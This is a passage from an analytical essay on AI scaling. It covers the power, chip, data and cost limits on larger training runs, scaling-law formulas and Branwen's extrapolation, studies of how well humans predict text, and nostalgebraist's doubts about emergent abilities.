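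Epoch expected electricity to be the first limit on larger training runs. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, which need about 1,700 watts each, including cooling and supporting equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch assumed that chips would become four times as efficient, that developers would double efficiency again by using less precise numbers, and that training would last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1 did, or roughly 6 gigawatts. All the data centres in the United States were then using about 20 gigawatts on average.

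Epoch's later estimates are close to this. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reported in April 2025 that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts if trends continued. A white paper by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute gave a range of 4 to 16 gigawatts for the largest training runs of 2030. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* puts the capacity of all AI data centres in the United States at about 5 gigawatts, and training's share of AI's power use at only around a third.

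Electricity is harder to get quickly than to pay for. Epoch AI calculated that by 2030 power would add about 40% to the cost of the chips. Companies can build gas and solar plants in under two years, but new transmission lines typically take about ten, and the average wait to connect a power plant to the American grid had recently reached five. A company that decides in 2028 that it needs 10 gigawatts may not get them by 2030 at any price, unless it generates the power on site.

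Chip output is a separate constraint. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, and if one laboratory can secure about a fifth of the supply, the world would need around 100 million. Factories can etch enough silicon for this, but there is less capacity for making the fast memory that AI chips use and for joining it to the processor, a process called advanced packaging. When Epoch AI wrote, analysts expected Nvidia to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the chips it makes for Google. So far, chip output has kept up reasonably well with what the forecast requires.

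Data is the most uncertain of the four. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, some 30 times as much as the largest known training sets. Developers now increase a model's parameters and training data in proportion, so using 30 times the data means using 30 times the parameters and 900 times the compute. The total is about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, less than half of what Epoch considered feasible overall. Images and video might make up the difference, but nobody knows how much training on video improves a model's reasoning.

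Developers could also have models write new training text. Epoch calculated that this might roughly double the compute needed for a run, because producing good enough text would take about as much compute as training on it. DeepMind did something similar with AlphaGo Zero, using about 100 times as much compute to simulate games as to train the network. But writing is usually harder to judge than a game, which has a clear winner. Models trained largely on other models' output can also get worse, so Epoch left this source out of its estimate.

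Communication delays limit the size of a training run, however many chips it uses. The chips process a batch of text in parallel, then combine their results and update the model before starting the next batch. If a company linked data centres across the United States with an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, light would take about 55 milliseconds to go round it. Each update needs two trips, so a 300-day run could make at most 240 million updates. With 60 million tokens in each batch, that is enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, far more than the power supply would allow.

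Delays inside a data centre matter more, because a network's layers must run one after another and larger models have more layers. Bigger batches help only until additional text in a batch teaches the model little. A later Epoch paper was less optimistic about present hardware. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of it, runs beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP become inefficient because the chips spend more time moving data than calculating. By the forum estimate, the largest training runs will reach that size in 2028. Developers can still go beyond it, but would get less training for each dollar unless chip designers or programmers found a way round the problem.

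The remaining constraint is money. Epoch expected the cluster for a 2 × 10²⁹ run to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and PYMNTS puts the leading machine of 2030 at $200 billion. Epoch argued that somebody might pay this because the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year, so even a small chance of automating much of their work could justify the expense. Investors would, however, have to believe in it for years before seeing returns. In a later report, *AI in 2030*, Epoch still considered growth likely to continue to the end of the decade. It listed investor sentiment among the most credible reasons why growth might not continue, along with strict regulation and shortages of chips or energy.

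### What another factor of 1,000 would cost

Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year, a little faster than the trend. It will be 25 times as large after two years and 625 times as large after four, and it will reach 1,000 times after:

log 1,000 / log 5 ≈ 4.3 years

The cost depends on how quickly prices fall. Epoch AI uses a trend in which a dollar buys twice as much GPU computation every two years. After 4.3 years, a dollar would buy about 4.4 times as much, so a run with 1,000 times the computation would cost around 225 times as much as the first. Starting from GPT-3's $5 million in 2020, this gives $1.1 billion in late 2024, close to Jones's budget and a few months before Grok 3.

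By the same arithmetic, if a training run costs $1 billion at the end of 2026, one using a thousand times as much compute would cost about $225 billion in early 2031. If prices did not fall at all, it would cost $1 trillion. Most of the increase in compute therefore has to come from higher spending, which would need to grow by a factor of about 3.5 every year. Epoch estimated that spending on training runs has actually grown by a factor of 2.5 a year. At that rate, with the same fall in prices, the thousandfold increase would take about five and a half years.

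A thousandfold increase on the 2026 estimate would also mean a training run of 1.3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, more than six times what Epoch thought feasible by 2030. A run that size is only about 1.4 times Epoch's central estimate of what chip output would allow (9 × 10²⁹ FLOP), but it is near the top of Epoch's range for what electricity supply would allow.

Spending can't rise by several times a year for long, because $225 billion is already a large sum even for the richest companies. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, at about the time that natural text runs out. Growth that took about six years after ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25. If this prediction is right, the next few years matter a great deal to the argument for alarm, because people will probably have much longer to prepare for any dangerous abilities that don't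 appear while compute is still growing quickly.

### Are hardware gains running out?

Predictions that growth in compute was about to stop have a poor record. *AI and Compute*, an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calculated that by December 2025 the largest training run would need more chips than all the world's cloud data centres had. Ten times as many chips would have delayed that date by only a year, because demand was projected to grow about tenfold a year, close to the pace of the 2010s. Growth slowed to about fourfold a year and the projected shortage did not happen, so the analysis was right that the earlier pace could not last.

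The article in Asterisk, written soon after GPT-4 appeared, had a more pessimistic scenario. Over 20 years, the speed of arithmetic on chips had increased 90,000-fold, while the speed at which ordinary memory could supply data had increased only 30-fold. In this scenario, compute could grow no more than threefold by 2030 unless training runs spent more and more time waiting for memory. Within two years of GPT-4's release, Grok 3 had used about 15 times as much compute as GPT-4. Engineers had used two of the possible solutions the article mentioned, stacked memory and programs that fetch data less often.

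Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for methods that make AI models cheaper to run, has made two such predictions. Posting as tim_dettmers while he was a doctoral student, apparently in about 2020, he wrote that hardware would reach its physical boundaries "within a couple of years". Chips can't have parts smaller than atoms, they can shed only so much heat from a given area, and signals can't travel faster than light. He thought a further hundredfold increase in capability was realistic, with perhaps another ten- to hundredfold from networks that spread better across many chips. He did not think companies could simply add chips, because doubling the number of chips sometimes doubled the training time.

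His date was wrong, and so was his objection to adding chips, since clusters have grown to 100,000 chips or more. His numbers are harder to judge. If his limit is read narrowly as two orders of magnitude, developers passed it by 2025. With the extra allowance, the limit is three to four orders of magnitude, and the 2026 estimate of about 3.6 above GPT-3 is within that range.

In December 2025, Dettmers returned to the subject in the essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system that can do any intellectual work a person can. The essay argues that the gains from better hardware are nearly used up. This is plausible partly because some recent gains cannot be repeated. An H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and going from 8 bits to 4 can bring a similar gain, but only two more halvings are possible before a number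 has a single bit. Dettmers helped develop these low-precision methods, and wrote in January 2026 that he had left the field partly because it was reaching diminishing returns.

He also has some support from Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, which fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Almost all of their progress came from smaller transistors and more processing cores. Since a transistor can't shrink below about the size of a silicon atom, the model predicts that the performance of GPUs of the present kind will level off between 2027 and 2035.

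Dan Fu, who leads a team writing low-level GPU programs at the cloud company Together AI, replied that developers are far from using up the hardware they already have. Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* summarizes his case. Leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and models answering users often use less than 10%. Fu adds that current models don't yet reflect the newest chips, because they were trained on machines installed some time before their release. Together AI makes its money from AI computing, so it has an interest in this view, but chip utilization is a technical question.

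Training could use chips more efficiently, as Fu says, but the possible gain is fairly small. Raising utilization from 20% to 100% would be a fivefold gain, and nobody reaches 100%. Asterisk put the practical range at 30 to 75%, so a gain of two or three times is more realistic, which is less than a year of growth at the recent rate. Chips also sit idle largely because they are waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Some of what Fu counts as waste therefore comes from the physical constraints Dettmers describes, which better programs can only partly avoid.

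Fu's case is stronger for running finished models, where utilization is lowest. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Each unit of computing capacity therefore supported nearly twice as much useful work as a year earlier. Better software, faster memory and better networks could each have contributed. Hardware and software together were still improving quickly in 2026.

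Even if Dettmers is right this time, the effect over the next few years would be limited. In the example above, a halt in price improvements would make the early 2031 run about 4.4 times more expensive. With spending growing 2.5 times a year, a tenfold increase in compute would take about two and a half years instead of just under two, and a thousandfold increase about seven and a half years instead of five and a half. The halt would matter much more in the 2030s, when companies can no longer multiply their spending and cheaper computation may be the main remaining source of growth.

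## What do scaling laws predict about a much larger model?

A company planning a training run a thousand times larger than its last one can use a scaling law to estimate the loss it will get for the money. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen used the law fitted to GPT-3 to estimate that a model would need 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute to predict text as well as a person does, and that this would happen in 2027. He admitted that he was extrapolating "irresponsibly", but this is the most explicit forecast in the essay, and readers can check all its inputs.

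### The formulas and the experiments behind them

Kaplan and colleagues fitted a separate formula to each of three quantities. Besides the one for parameters, they gave one for the number of training tokens, D, and one for training compute, C, in petaflop/s-days:

L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

The loss is in nats per token. One nat is about 1.44 bits, because nats use the natural logarithm and bits use the logarithm to base 2.

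"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" bases its parameter formula on models of many sizes, trained until they had almost stopped improving on WebText2, a collection of 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. For the data formula, the researchers trained one model design on smaller and smaller parts of that collection, down to 22 million tokens, and stopped each run when the loss on unseen text stopped falling. For the compute formula, they used all their runs to find the model size that did best at each compute budget.

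Brown and colleagues varied only the size of the model. They trained eight models, from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 300 billion tokens each. The best loss for a given amount of compute followed this formula:

L = 2.57 × C^−0.048

Kaplan and colleagues' compute formula, fitted before GPT-3 existed, gives almost the same loss at GPT-3's scale (1.76 nats, compared with 1.73). Neither formula includes an irreducible loss, so both wrongly imply that enough compute would reduce the loss to almost zero. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues fitted similar curves to images, video and mathematics problems. They found an irreducible loss for each, but could not find one for text, even with GPT-3's results.

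Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, varied size and data together. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Their formula is usually called the Chinchilla law, after the model they built to test their findings:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

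The 1.69 is the irreducible loss. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, N, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. For a model with GPT-3's number of parameters and training tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25, or 2.00 nats, so the shortage of data adds about four times as much loss as the shortage of parameters.

This contradicted Kaplan and colleagues, who advised using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues would increase model size and text by about 3.2 times each. They attributed the difference partly to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters and which developers lower gradually during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run. The loss partway through a long schedule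 is higher than the final loss of a run planned to end at that point, and this distorted their comparison of model size with data.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tasks.

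### Branwen's calculation

GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so its formula gives:

L = 2.57 × 3,640^−0.048 ≈ 1.73 nats per token

A loss of 1.73 nats corresponds to giving the true next token a probability of about 18%, taking a geometric average. Branwen guessed that GPT-3's error was about twice a person's, which puts people at 0.86 nats, or a probability of 42%. He then worked out how much compute the formula requires for a loss of 0.86:

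C = (2.57 / 0.86)^(1/0.048) ≈ 8 × 10⁹ petaflop/s-days

This is 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, or about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. GPT-3's compute cost $5 million, so at the same price per FLOP, this would cost about $11 trillion.

The date came from a separate trend: the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months. A 2.2-million-fold increase takes a little over 21 doublings. Branwen allowed 22, which would take just over six years and end in 2027. He noted that most people expected the trend to break down soon, and that predictions like this one were a good reason to think so. He also considered the case where developers waited for prices to fall. By one estimate, better hardware and algorithms together halved the cost of a given level of performance every 16 months, so the run would cost around $1 billion in 2038.

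Growth in compute slowed to about fourfold a year, so the people who expected the trend to break were right. Branwen's run would need 3.5 times as much compute as Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. If compute grew fourfold a year from the forum estimate for the largest models of 2026, it would be enough for Branwen's run in about 2031.

The formula also gives predictions for systems of a size that developers have already built. A run with 1,600 times GPT-3's compute, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would be a little larger than Grok 3's and smaller than the forum estimate for 2026. The formula predicts a loss of 1.22 nats, 30% below GPT-3's, which would raise the average probability of the true next token from 18% to 30%. To test this, someone would have to measure a newer model's loss on the text that Brown and colleagues used, split into the same tokens, because both the text and the tokens affect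 the loss.

Extrapolating this far also magnifies small errors in the exponent. With GPT-3's exponent of 0.048, halving the loss takes 1.9 million times as much compute. With Kaplan and colleagues' 0.050, it takes about 1 million times as much, and with the 0.057 they reported before correcting for inefficient training, only 190,000 times. All three exponents fit the small models of 2020 reasonably well, but the sizes they imply for Branwen's run differ by up to a factor of ten.

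### Did GPT-3 halve the loss?

GPT-3's loss was about a quarter lower than GPT-2's, which is close to the 30% fall that Kaplan and colleagues' formula for parameters predicts. Branwen wrote that the loss had halved, from about 3.3 to 1.73, and asked what another large fall would bring, but he gave the first number in bits and the second in nats. He got 3.3 from GPT-2's perplexity, which was about 10. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 10 equally likely options, which is 3.32 bits or 2.30 nats. The loss therefore fell from about 2.30 to 1.73 nats.

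Even the corrected comparison mixes two sets of text. GPT-2's figure is for WebText, while GPT-3's comes from a curve that Brown and colleagues fitted to the losses on their own validation text. They also report results for both models on two tests. On the Penn Tree Bank, a standard collection of English text, perplexity fell from 35.8 to 20.5, a 16% fall in loss. On LAMBADA, perplexity fell from 8.6 to 3.0, and the loss did fall by half.

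LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and its designers chose passages where readers need the wider context to guess that word. The large improvement on this test supports Branwen's view that a modest fall in average loss can hide a large gain on the hard parts of a text. GPT-3's training data accidentally included some of the LAMBADA passages, but Brown and colleagues judged that this made a negligible difference.

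Correcting the units helps Branwen's argument. He thought that a 50% fall had produced GPT-3's new abilities, and that a thousandfold increase in compute would bring a smaller fall of about 30%. If GPT-3's abilities came with a fall of only 25%, the next thousandfold increase should bring a fall at least as large.

### How a floor changes the answer

The floor matters more than the units. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) identifies the floor with the entropy of the text, which is the uncertainty about the next token that even a perfect predictor would have. This entropy depends on the text and on how far back the predictor can look, but not otherwise on the model. On average, more context never makes the next token harder for a perfect predictor to predict, so a model that reads a whole book at once may have a lower floor than GPT-3, which could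 read only 2,048 tokens at a time.

The two formulas diverge as compute grows:

| Compute, relative to GPT-3 | Loss by GPT-3's formula, no floor | Loss by the Chinchilla formula, floor of 1.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| 1,600 | 1.22 | 1.78 |
| 2.2 million | 0.86 | 1.72 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.69 |

The Chinchilla figures for the larger runs assume the best division of compute between parameters and data. The levels in the two columns are not comparable, because Hoffmann and colleagues used a different collection of text. If they were comparable, GPT-3's loss of 1.73 would already have been within 0.04 nats of the lowest loss the Chinchilla formula allows. The useful comparison is how much the losses fall. GPT-3's formula predicts a fall of 30% with 1,600 times the compute and 50% with 2.2 million times. The Chinchilla formula predicts falls of 11% and 14% for the same increases.

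Branwen's calculation can be redone with a floor of 0.5 nats for GPT-3's text and the rest of the formula adjusted so that it still matches GPT-3's loss and the slope of the curve at that point. Reaching 0.86 nats then takes about 85 million times GPT-3's compute. With a floor of 0.8, it takes 24 trillion times. If the floor is 0.86 or higher, no amount of compute is enough. These floors are only illustrative, but nobody could rule them out in 2020, when Henighan and colleagues could not estimate a floor for text.

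Kaplan and colleagues' formulas for compute and data begin to contradict each other at a loss of roughly 1.7 nats, which they had suggested might be close to the entropy of text. That figure is almost identical to the Chinchilla floor. The match may be a coincidence, since the two groups used different text and Kaplan and colleagues described their number as highly uncertain.

The exact value of the Chinchilla floor is also doubtful. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed the original data, refitted the same kind of formula and got substantially different numbers. The formula as originally published did not fit the reconstructed data well. Hoffmann and colleagues had themselves noticed that the best loss for each budget did not follow a perfectly straight line, but left this for later work. Because of the curve, extrapolating from small models gives a different result than extrapolating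 from larger ones.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well the formula extrapolates. The formula fitted the original runs well when the researchers used all of them. They then fitted it only to the runs that used less compute and used it to predict the runs that used more, with a 50-fold gap in compute between the two groups. The predictions got worse as the gap grew. The gap is almost 900-fold between Gopher's compute, where Hoffmann and colleagues checked their advice, and a run with 1,600 times GPT-3's compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local descriptions of the data, whose slopes can differ from one set of experiments to another.

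So a floor must exist, but its height is uncertain. Branwen's 2.2 million is probably a lower bound for his target, unless better methods change the curve.

### How well do people predict text?

Branwen had no measurement of how well people predict the kind of text that GPT-3 learned from, so he relied on two indirect comparisons. OpenAI had claimed that people have a perplexity of 1 to 2 on LAMBADA, but gave no source. On the One Billion Word Benchmark, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 43, and the figure cited for people was 12.

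*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) traced the figure of 12 to earlier researchers who had asked people to rate how human various sentences looked, on a scale from 0 to 3. Those researchers fitted a curve relating the ratings to the perplexity of the models that wrote the sentences, then extended it far beyond the best of those models to the point where a human writer should fall. They had not asked people to predict anything, and Shlegeris and colleagues rejected the result.

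Branwen also gave another figure for human performance, 0.7 bits per character, which conflicts with his 0.86 nats per token. Kaplan and colleagues counted about 4.3 characters per token in WebText2. At that rate, GPT-3's 1.73 nats per token is 0.58 bits per character, so GPT-3 already predicted text better than people. By GPT-3's formula, models would have passed 0.7 bits per character with about a fiftieth of GPT-3's compute. The conversion is rough because the texts differ, but the choice of human figure can move the date when models match people from 2027 to before GPT-3 existed.

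Shlegeris and colleagues ran two experiments that directly measured how well people predict text. In the first, 60 people read passages of web text one token at a time, guessing each token before seeing it. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same text, and even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice did not seem to help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%.

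Part of this gap may arise because people don't naturally divide text into tokens, as a language model does. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. They were unsure whether this was because word fragments had confused people or because the filter also removed many rare names, which models know better than people do.

Models are trained to give a probability to every possible next token, not only to guess the most likely one, so the second experiment estimated people's perplexity. Because nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, 54 people saw a passage with two possible next tokens, the real one and one proposed by a small version of GPT-2, and judged how likely each was to be right. Enough of these comparisons make it possible to estimate the probability that a person gives the real token. If someone considers "cat"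 twice as likely as the true word "dog", and no other word is possible, that person gives "dog" a probability of one in three.

People did worse than GPT-2-large and a model with 1.3 billion parameters on this measure too. The method has weaknesses. It used only 120 passages and assumed everyone would assign the same probabilities and answer to earn the most points. In tests on language models whose true loss was known, it was wrong by up to half a bit. But the gap Shlegeris and colleagues found between people and language models was much larger than that.

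Branwen's date of 2027 was therefore far too late as a forecast of when models would match people at predicting text, because GPT-2-large had already done so in 2019. But that model could not do most of the things people do with language, so matching people's average loss is a poor definition of human-level intelligence. One reason, according to *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024), is that models store more general knowledge than any person, which helps them predict text, but may still be bad at planning.

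Branwen can reply that he had a more demanding standard in mind, that the model must predict every passage as well as a person would, including the ones that require reasoning. A model can have a better average than a person because it knows more names and stock phrases, and still do worse on those passages. This is a fair defence of the idea, but it means that we can't tell from the average loss, which scaling laws predict, when a model has met his standard.

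### Poor returns and what they buy

Even without a floor, the loss falls slowly because the exponent is small. By GPT-3's formula, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 10%. Equal reductions also take larger multiples of compute as the loss falls. Lowering the loss by the first 0.1 nats, from 1.73 to 1.63, takes 3.5 times as much compute, or about $12 million more at 2020 prices. Going from 0.96 to 0.86, the last 0.1 nats before Branwen's target, takes ten times as much compute and would cost about $10 trillion.

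AI has improved quickly, even though the scaling laws that encouraged developers to build larger models describe very poor returns. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this the scaling paradox. If ability depended on loss in a simple way, the poor returns would be a strong argument against alarm, because developers would run out of money long before the models became much better.

The usual reply is that small falls in loss may matter a great deal, partly because the loss is an average per token and its effect builds up over a long text. If a model's loss falls by 0.01 nats, the probability it gives to a typical passage of 1,000 tokens rises by a factor of about 22,000. A change of less than 1% in the loss can therefore make a large difference to how well the model fits a whole document, though this doesn't prove that the model has learned anything useful.

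Chinchilla provides better evidence. It used the same amount of compute as Gopher but divided it better between parameters and text. Its loss on a sample of ordinary web text was only 3.5% lower than Gopher's, but it scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, which was more than seven points above Gopher. This is only one comparison, though, and DeepMind also gave Chinchilla a better procedure for adjusting its parameters. The extra training text probably taught it more facts as well as making it a better predictor.

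Henighan and colleagues found something similar with images. They trained models to generate pictures one pixel at a time, then trained them further to name the object in a picture. Performance at naming objects kept improving with model size, even after the loss on generating pictures had almost reached its floor. The last small reductions in that loss evidently reflected information that was also useful for naming objects.

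A model's distance from the floor, the lowest loss any model could reach, may be a better measure of progress than the loss itself, as Kaplan and colleagues suggested. By the Chinchilla formula, a run with 1,600 times GPT-3's compute has a loss only 11% lower than GPT-3's, but it closes 73% of the gap between GPT-3's loss and the floor. The floor makes Branwen's target unreachable, but measuring progress against it makes the next thousandfold increase in compute look more valuable.

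But Henighan and colleagues also have a result that favours the sceptics. They trained models on mathematics problems and then tested them on harder problems than any in the training set. Larger models did better on the harder problems, but size gave no advantage among models that were equally good at the familiar ones. If language models behave the same way, lower loss will make them better at the kinds of task in their training text, but greater size will not add a separate ability to go beyond those tasks.

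Scaling laws predict only a model's loss, so they can't be used to decide between these views. Whether a much larger model will have new abilities depends on how loss relates to performance on tasks, and researchers have to measure that relation separately.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

All these formulas describe models that learn by predicting text. Developers now also use compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. They use more compute for inference too, letting a trained model write out long chains of reasoning or try a problem several times. Neither is meant to lower the loss on ordinary text, so GPT-3's curve does not include any gains from them.

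Branwen saw early signs that both could matter. He estimated that a Go program like AlphaGo would gain several hundred Elo rating points if its owners used the training hardware to run copies of the finished network and search through more moves. A player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about ten games out of eleven.

His example for reinforcement learning was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. OpenAI later trained a second version from scratch, using what it had learned from building the first. The new version needed 20% of the training and beat the original in 98% of games. Wojciech Zaremba, who worked at OpenAI, recalled that some colleagues had suspected reinforcement learning was a dead end before existing methods turned out to work extremely well at a larger scale.

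Results for both kinds of compute usually appear as success rates, which have to level off because they can't exceed 100%, and can level off much lower. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem each time it tries, the attempts are independent, and a program can recognise a correct answer. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.9^k, or 65% after 10 attempts and over 99.9% after 100. Now suppose only half the problems on a test are like this and the model can never solve the others. Its score rises from 5% with one attempt per problem to 33% with ten, and then levels off at 50% however much compute goes into further attempts.

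Reinforcement learning can get stuck for the same reason. If a model never solves a task, training has no successful attempt to reinforce, unless developers add easier versions or give credit for partial progress. A better base model could raise the level at which both curves flatten, because it might occasionally solve problems that its predecessor never could. The three kinds of compute would then depend on one another, and a forecast based on only one could be too high or too low.

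Extra attempts help less when no program can check the answers. Software can often check a proof or a piece of code, but somebody has to read a hundred business plans to find the good one. Gains from reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming may therefore not carry over to work that is harder to judge.

Outsiders can't yet say how much each kind of compute contributed to the progress of 2025 and 2026, because the leading companies don't publish how they divide it. This makes GPT-3's curve a less useful guide to the latest systems than it was to those of 2020. Even if the loss on ordinary text stopped falling, models could keep improving for a while through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. But the long, smooth record of the loss curve isn't evidence that those methods will keep producing improvements.

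## Do larger models gain new abilities or only improve at old ones?

By GPT-3's formula, a thousandfold increase in compute lowers a model's loss by a little under 30%. How much that matters depends on what the model learns as the loss falls. Branwen thought the most valuable abilities would come last. The writer nostalgebraist, who had read tens of thousands of text samples from language models, thought larger models would mostly make the same mistakes less often.

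### The last bits of loss

Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* uses the example of a sentence about a woman called Janelle, who ate some ice cream "because she likes sweet things like ice cream". Any reader would notice if "she" were changed to "he". A model that picks the pronoun at random gives the right one a probability of one half, which adds one bit to its loss. The sentence has 73 characters, so guessing adds about 0.014 bits per character, in line with Branwen's figure of under 0.02. Learning letter frequencies, which a model does first, lowers its loss at least 150 times as much as learning to pick the right pronoun.

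Branwen estimates that confusing living and dead people in a story adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character of text to a language model's average prediction error. Other mistakes he lists include writing that ice cream will melt in a freezer and losing track of a dozen dinner guests who are all scheming against each other. Few passages give a model the chance to make such mistakes, so avoiding them hardly changes the average. This is why Branwen calls the last bits of error the "deepest".

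He compares this with human decisions. Almost everyone can pick up a mug of tea without dropping it, but people differ in how they handle rare choices, and one bad decision among millions can put someone in prison. A tiny improvement in a person's average decision could therefore make a large difference if it came in important decisions.

Branwen also explains how an ability might appear abruptly. A network can probably memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up, so at first it memorises. Once the training text contains far more sums than the network can store, the general method becomes the more compact way to predict them, and the network may switch to it. It can then add numbers it has never seen, although its average loss has barely changed.

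Valuable abilities could therefore account for very little of the loss, but the next reduction in loss won't necessarily bring them. If a developer lowers the loss by another hundredth of a bit, the model may have become better at reasoning or only at remembering surnames, and the developer can't tell which from the loss alone.

### nostalgebraist's objection

In *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist accepts most of the case for scaling and denies only that the loss will fall fast enough for a feasible increase in size to make models much smarter. He wrote the post in July 2021 and published it that November as an unfinished draft, warning that he no longer fully endorsed it. He agrees that the loss will keep falling as developers add compute and data, and that it could reach the irreducible loss. He also agrees that a model that predicted text perfectly would have a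 large share of all human abilities, because it would have to be able to do things like continue an advanced mathematics textbook or write both sides of an argument between leading economists.

His objection is that Branwen's argument may imply that the abilities people care about are far away. If they lie in the last sliver of loss above the floor, a developer has to remove almost all the rest of that loss first, which might take one more order of magnitude of compute or a hundred. According to nostalgebraist, the enthusiasts' only evidence that these abilities were close was that GPT-3 seemed smarter than GPT-2, and he doubted that it was smarter.

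nostalgebraist pointed to the scores Brown and colleagues reported for GPT-3. With solved examples in the prompt, usually 10 to 100, GPT-3 did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, a Google model 500 times smaller. But BERT-Large had been fine-tuned, meaning it was trained further on examples of each task. nostalgebraist compares fine-tuning to putting food at the end of a maze, because it directly rewards a model for using any relevant ability it has. A prompt provides no such reward. A language model only continues text, and many of the people who wrote its training text were ignorant or careless, so a wrong answer may be a good prediction. Either GPT-3 was far more capable than its scores suggested, or a 500-fold increase in size had added very little.

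The comparison is weaker evidence against the scaling hypothesis than it looks. Researchers had to fine-tune BERT separately for each task, while a single GPT-3 handled all of them. The tests may also have been too easy to show a difference between the two models. nostalgebraist himself planned a section arguing that standard tests such as LAMBADA were poor measures of further progress, but he never wrote it. Branwen agreed with him about the tests and thought they mostly failed to measure what was new about GPT-3.

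nostalgebraist also doubted that GPT-3 learned new tasks from the examples in a prompt. No one can learn French from 100 pairs of sentences, yet such examples improved GPT-3's translations from French. He cites experiments by another pseudonymous writer, janus, who found that GPT-3's failures without examples were often total. It might produce a blank line or repeat the French sentence. When it did attempt a translation, it seemed to do about as well as it did with examples. On this account, the examples only told a competent translator that somebody wanted a translation.

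In a comment under the same post, janus reported that GPT-3 could sort five whole numbers correctly 28% of the time when the prompt described the task in plain English, and 50% of the time with ten examples. It succeeded 76% of the time with no examples when the prompt was laid out like documentation for the programming language Python. That layout contained no extra information about how to sort, so GPT-3 must already have had an ability that the other prompts did not bring out.

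Even so, janus believed that GPT-3 could learn from a prompt, and the word-unscrambling test by Brown and colleagues gives some reason to agree. One example should make that task fairly clear, but GPT-3 did much better with a hundred. The idea that examples clarify the task seems to explain the translation results well, but perhaps only partly explains other results.

The rest of nostalgebraist's evidence came from reading what models wrote. He had run a blog bot on successively larger models, from 774 million to 6.1 billion parameters, and couldn't name any ability it had gained at any step. He had also had GPT-3 continue an encyclopedia article about a Harry Potter film. In the continuation, Dumbledore died and then turned up alive in a hospital wing, and the plot summary became a cheerful review of the film. He wrote that larger models went longer before something like this happened, but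 that when they failed, they failed "exactly as hard".

This affects how to read a test score. Someone who gets half the questions wrong in a mathematics exam probably hasn't learned some of the methods. A language model with the same score may be able to use all the methods but fail at random or because of how a question is worded. nostalgebraist's impression is the judgement of one unusually experienced reader, based only on the models available in 2021.

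### How the forecast has fared

He expected the larger models of the future to be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine work with language, but would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. They would sound more and more as if they were reasoning, but he predicted that "little will come of it".

When he published the draft, he corrected two of its claims. He had written that nobody knew how GPT models would perform on a fairer test than hand-written prompts. But a March 2021 paper had introduced P-tuning, which tunes prompts through training and made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests. He knew of no such results for models as large as GPT-3.

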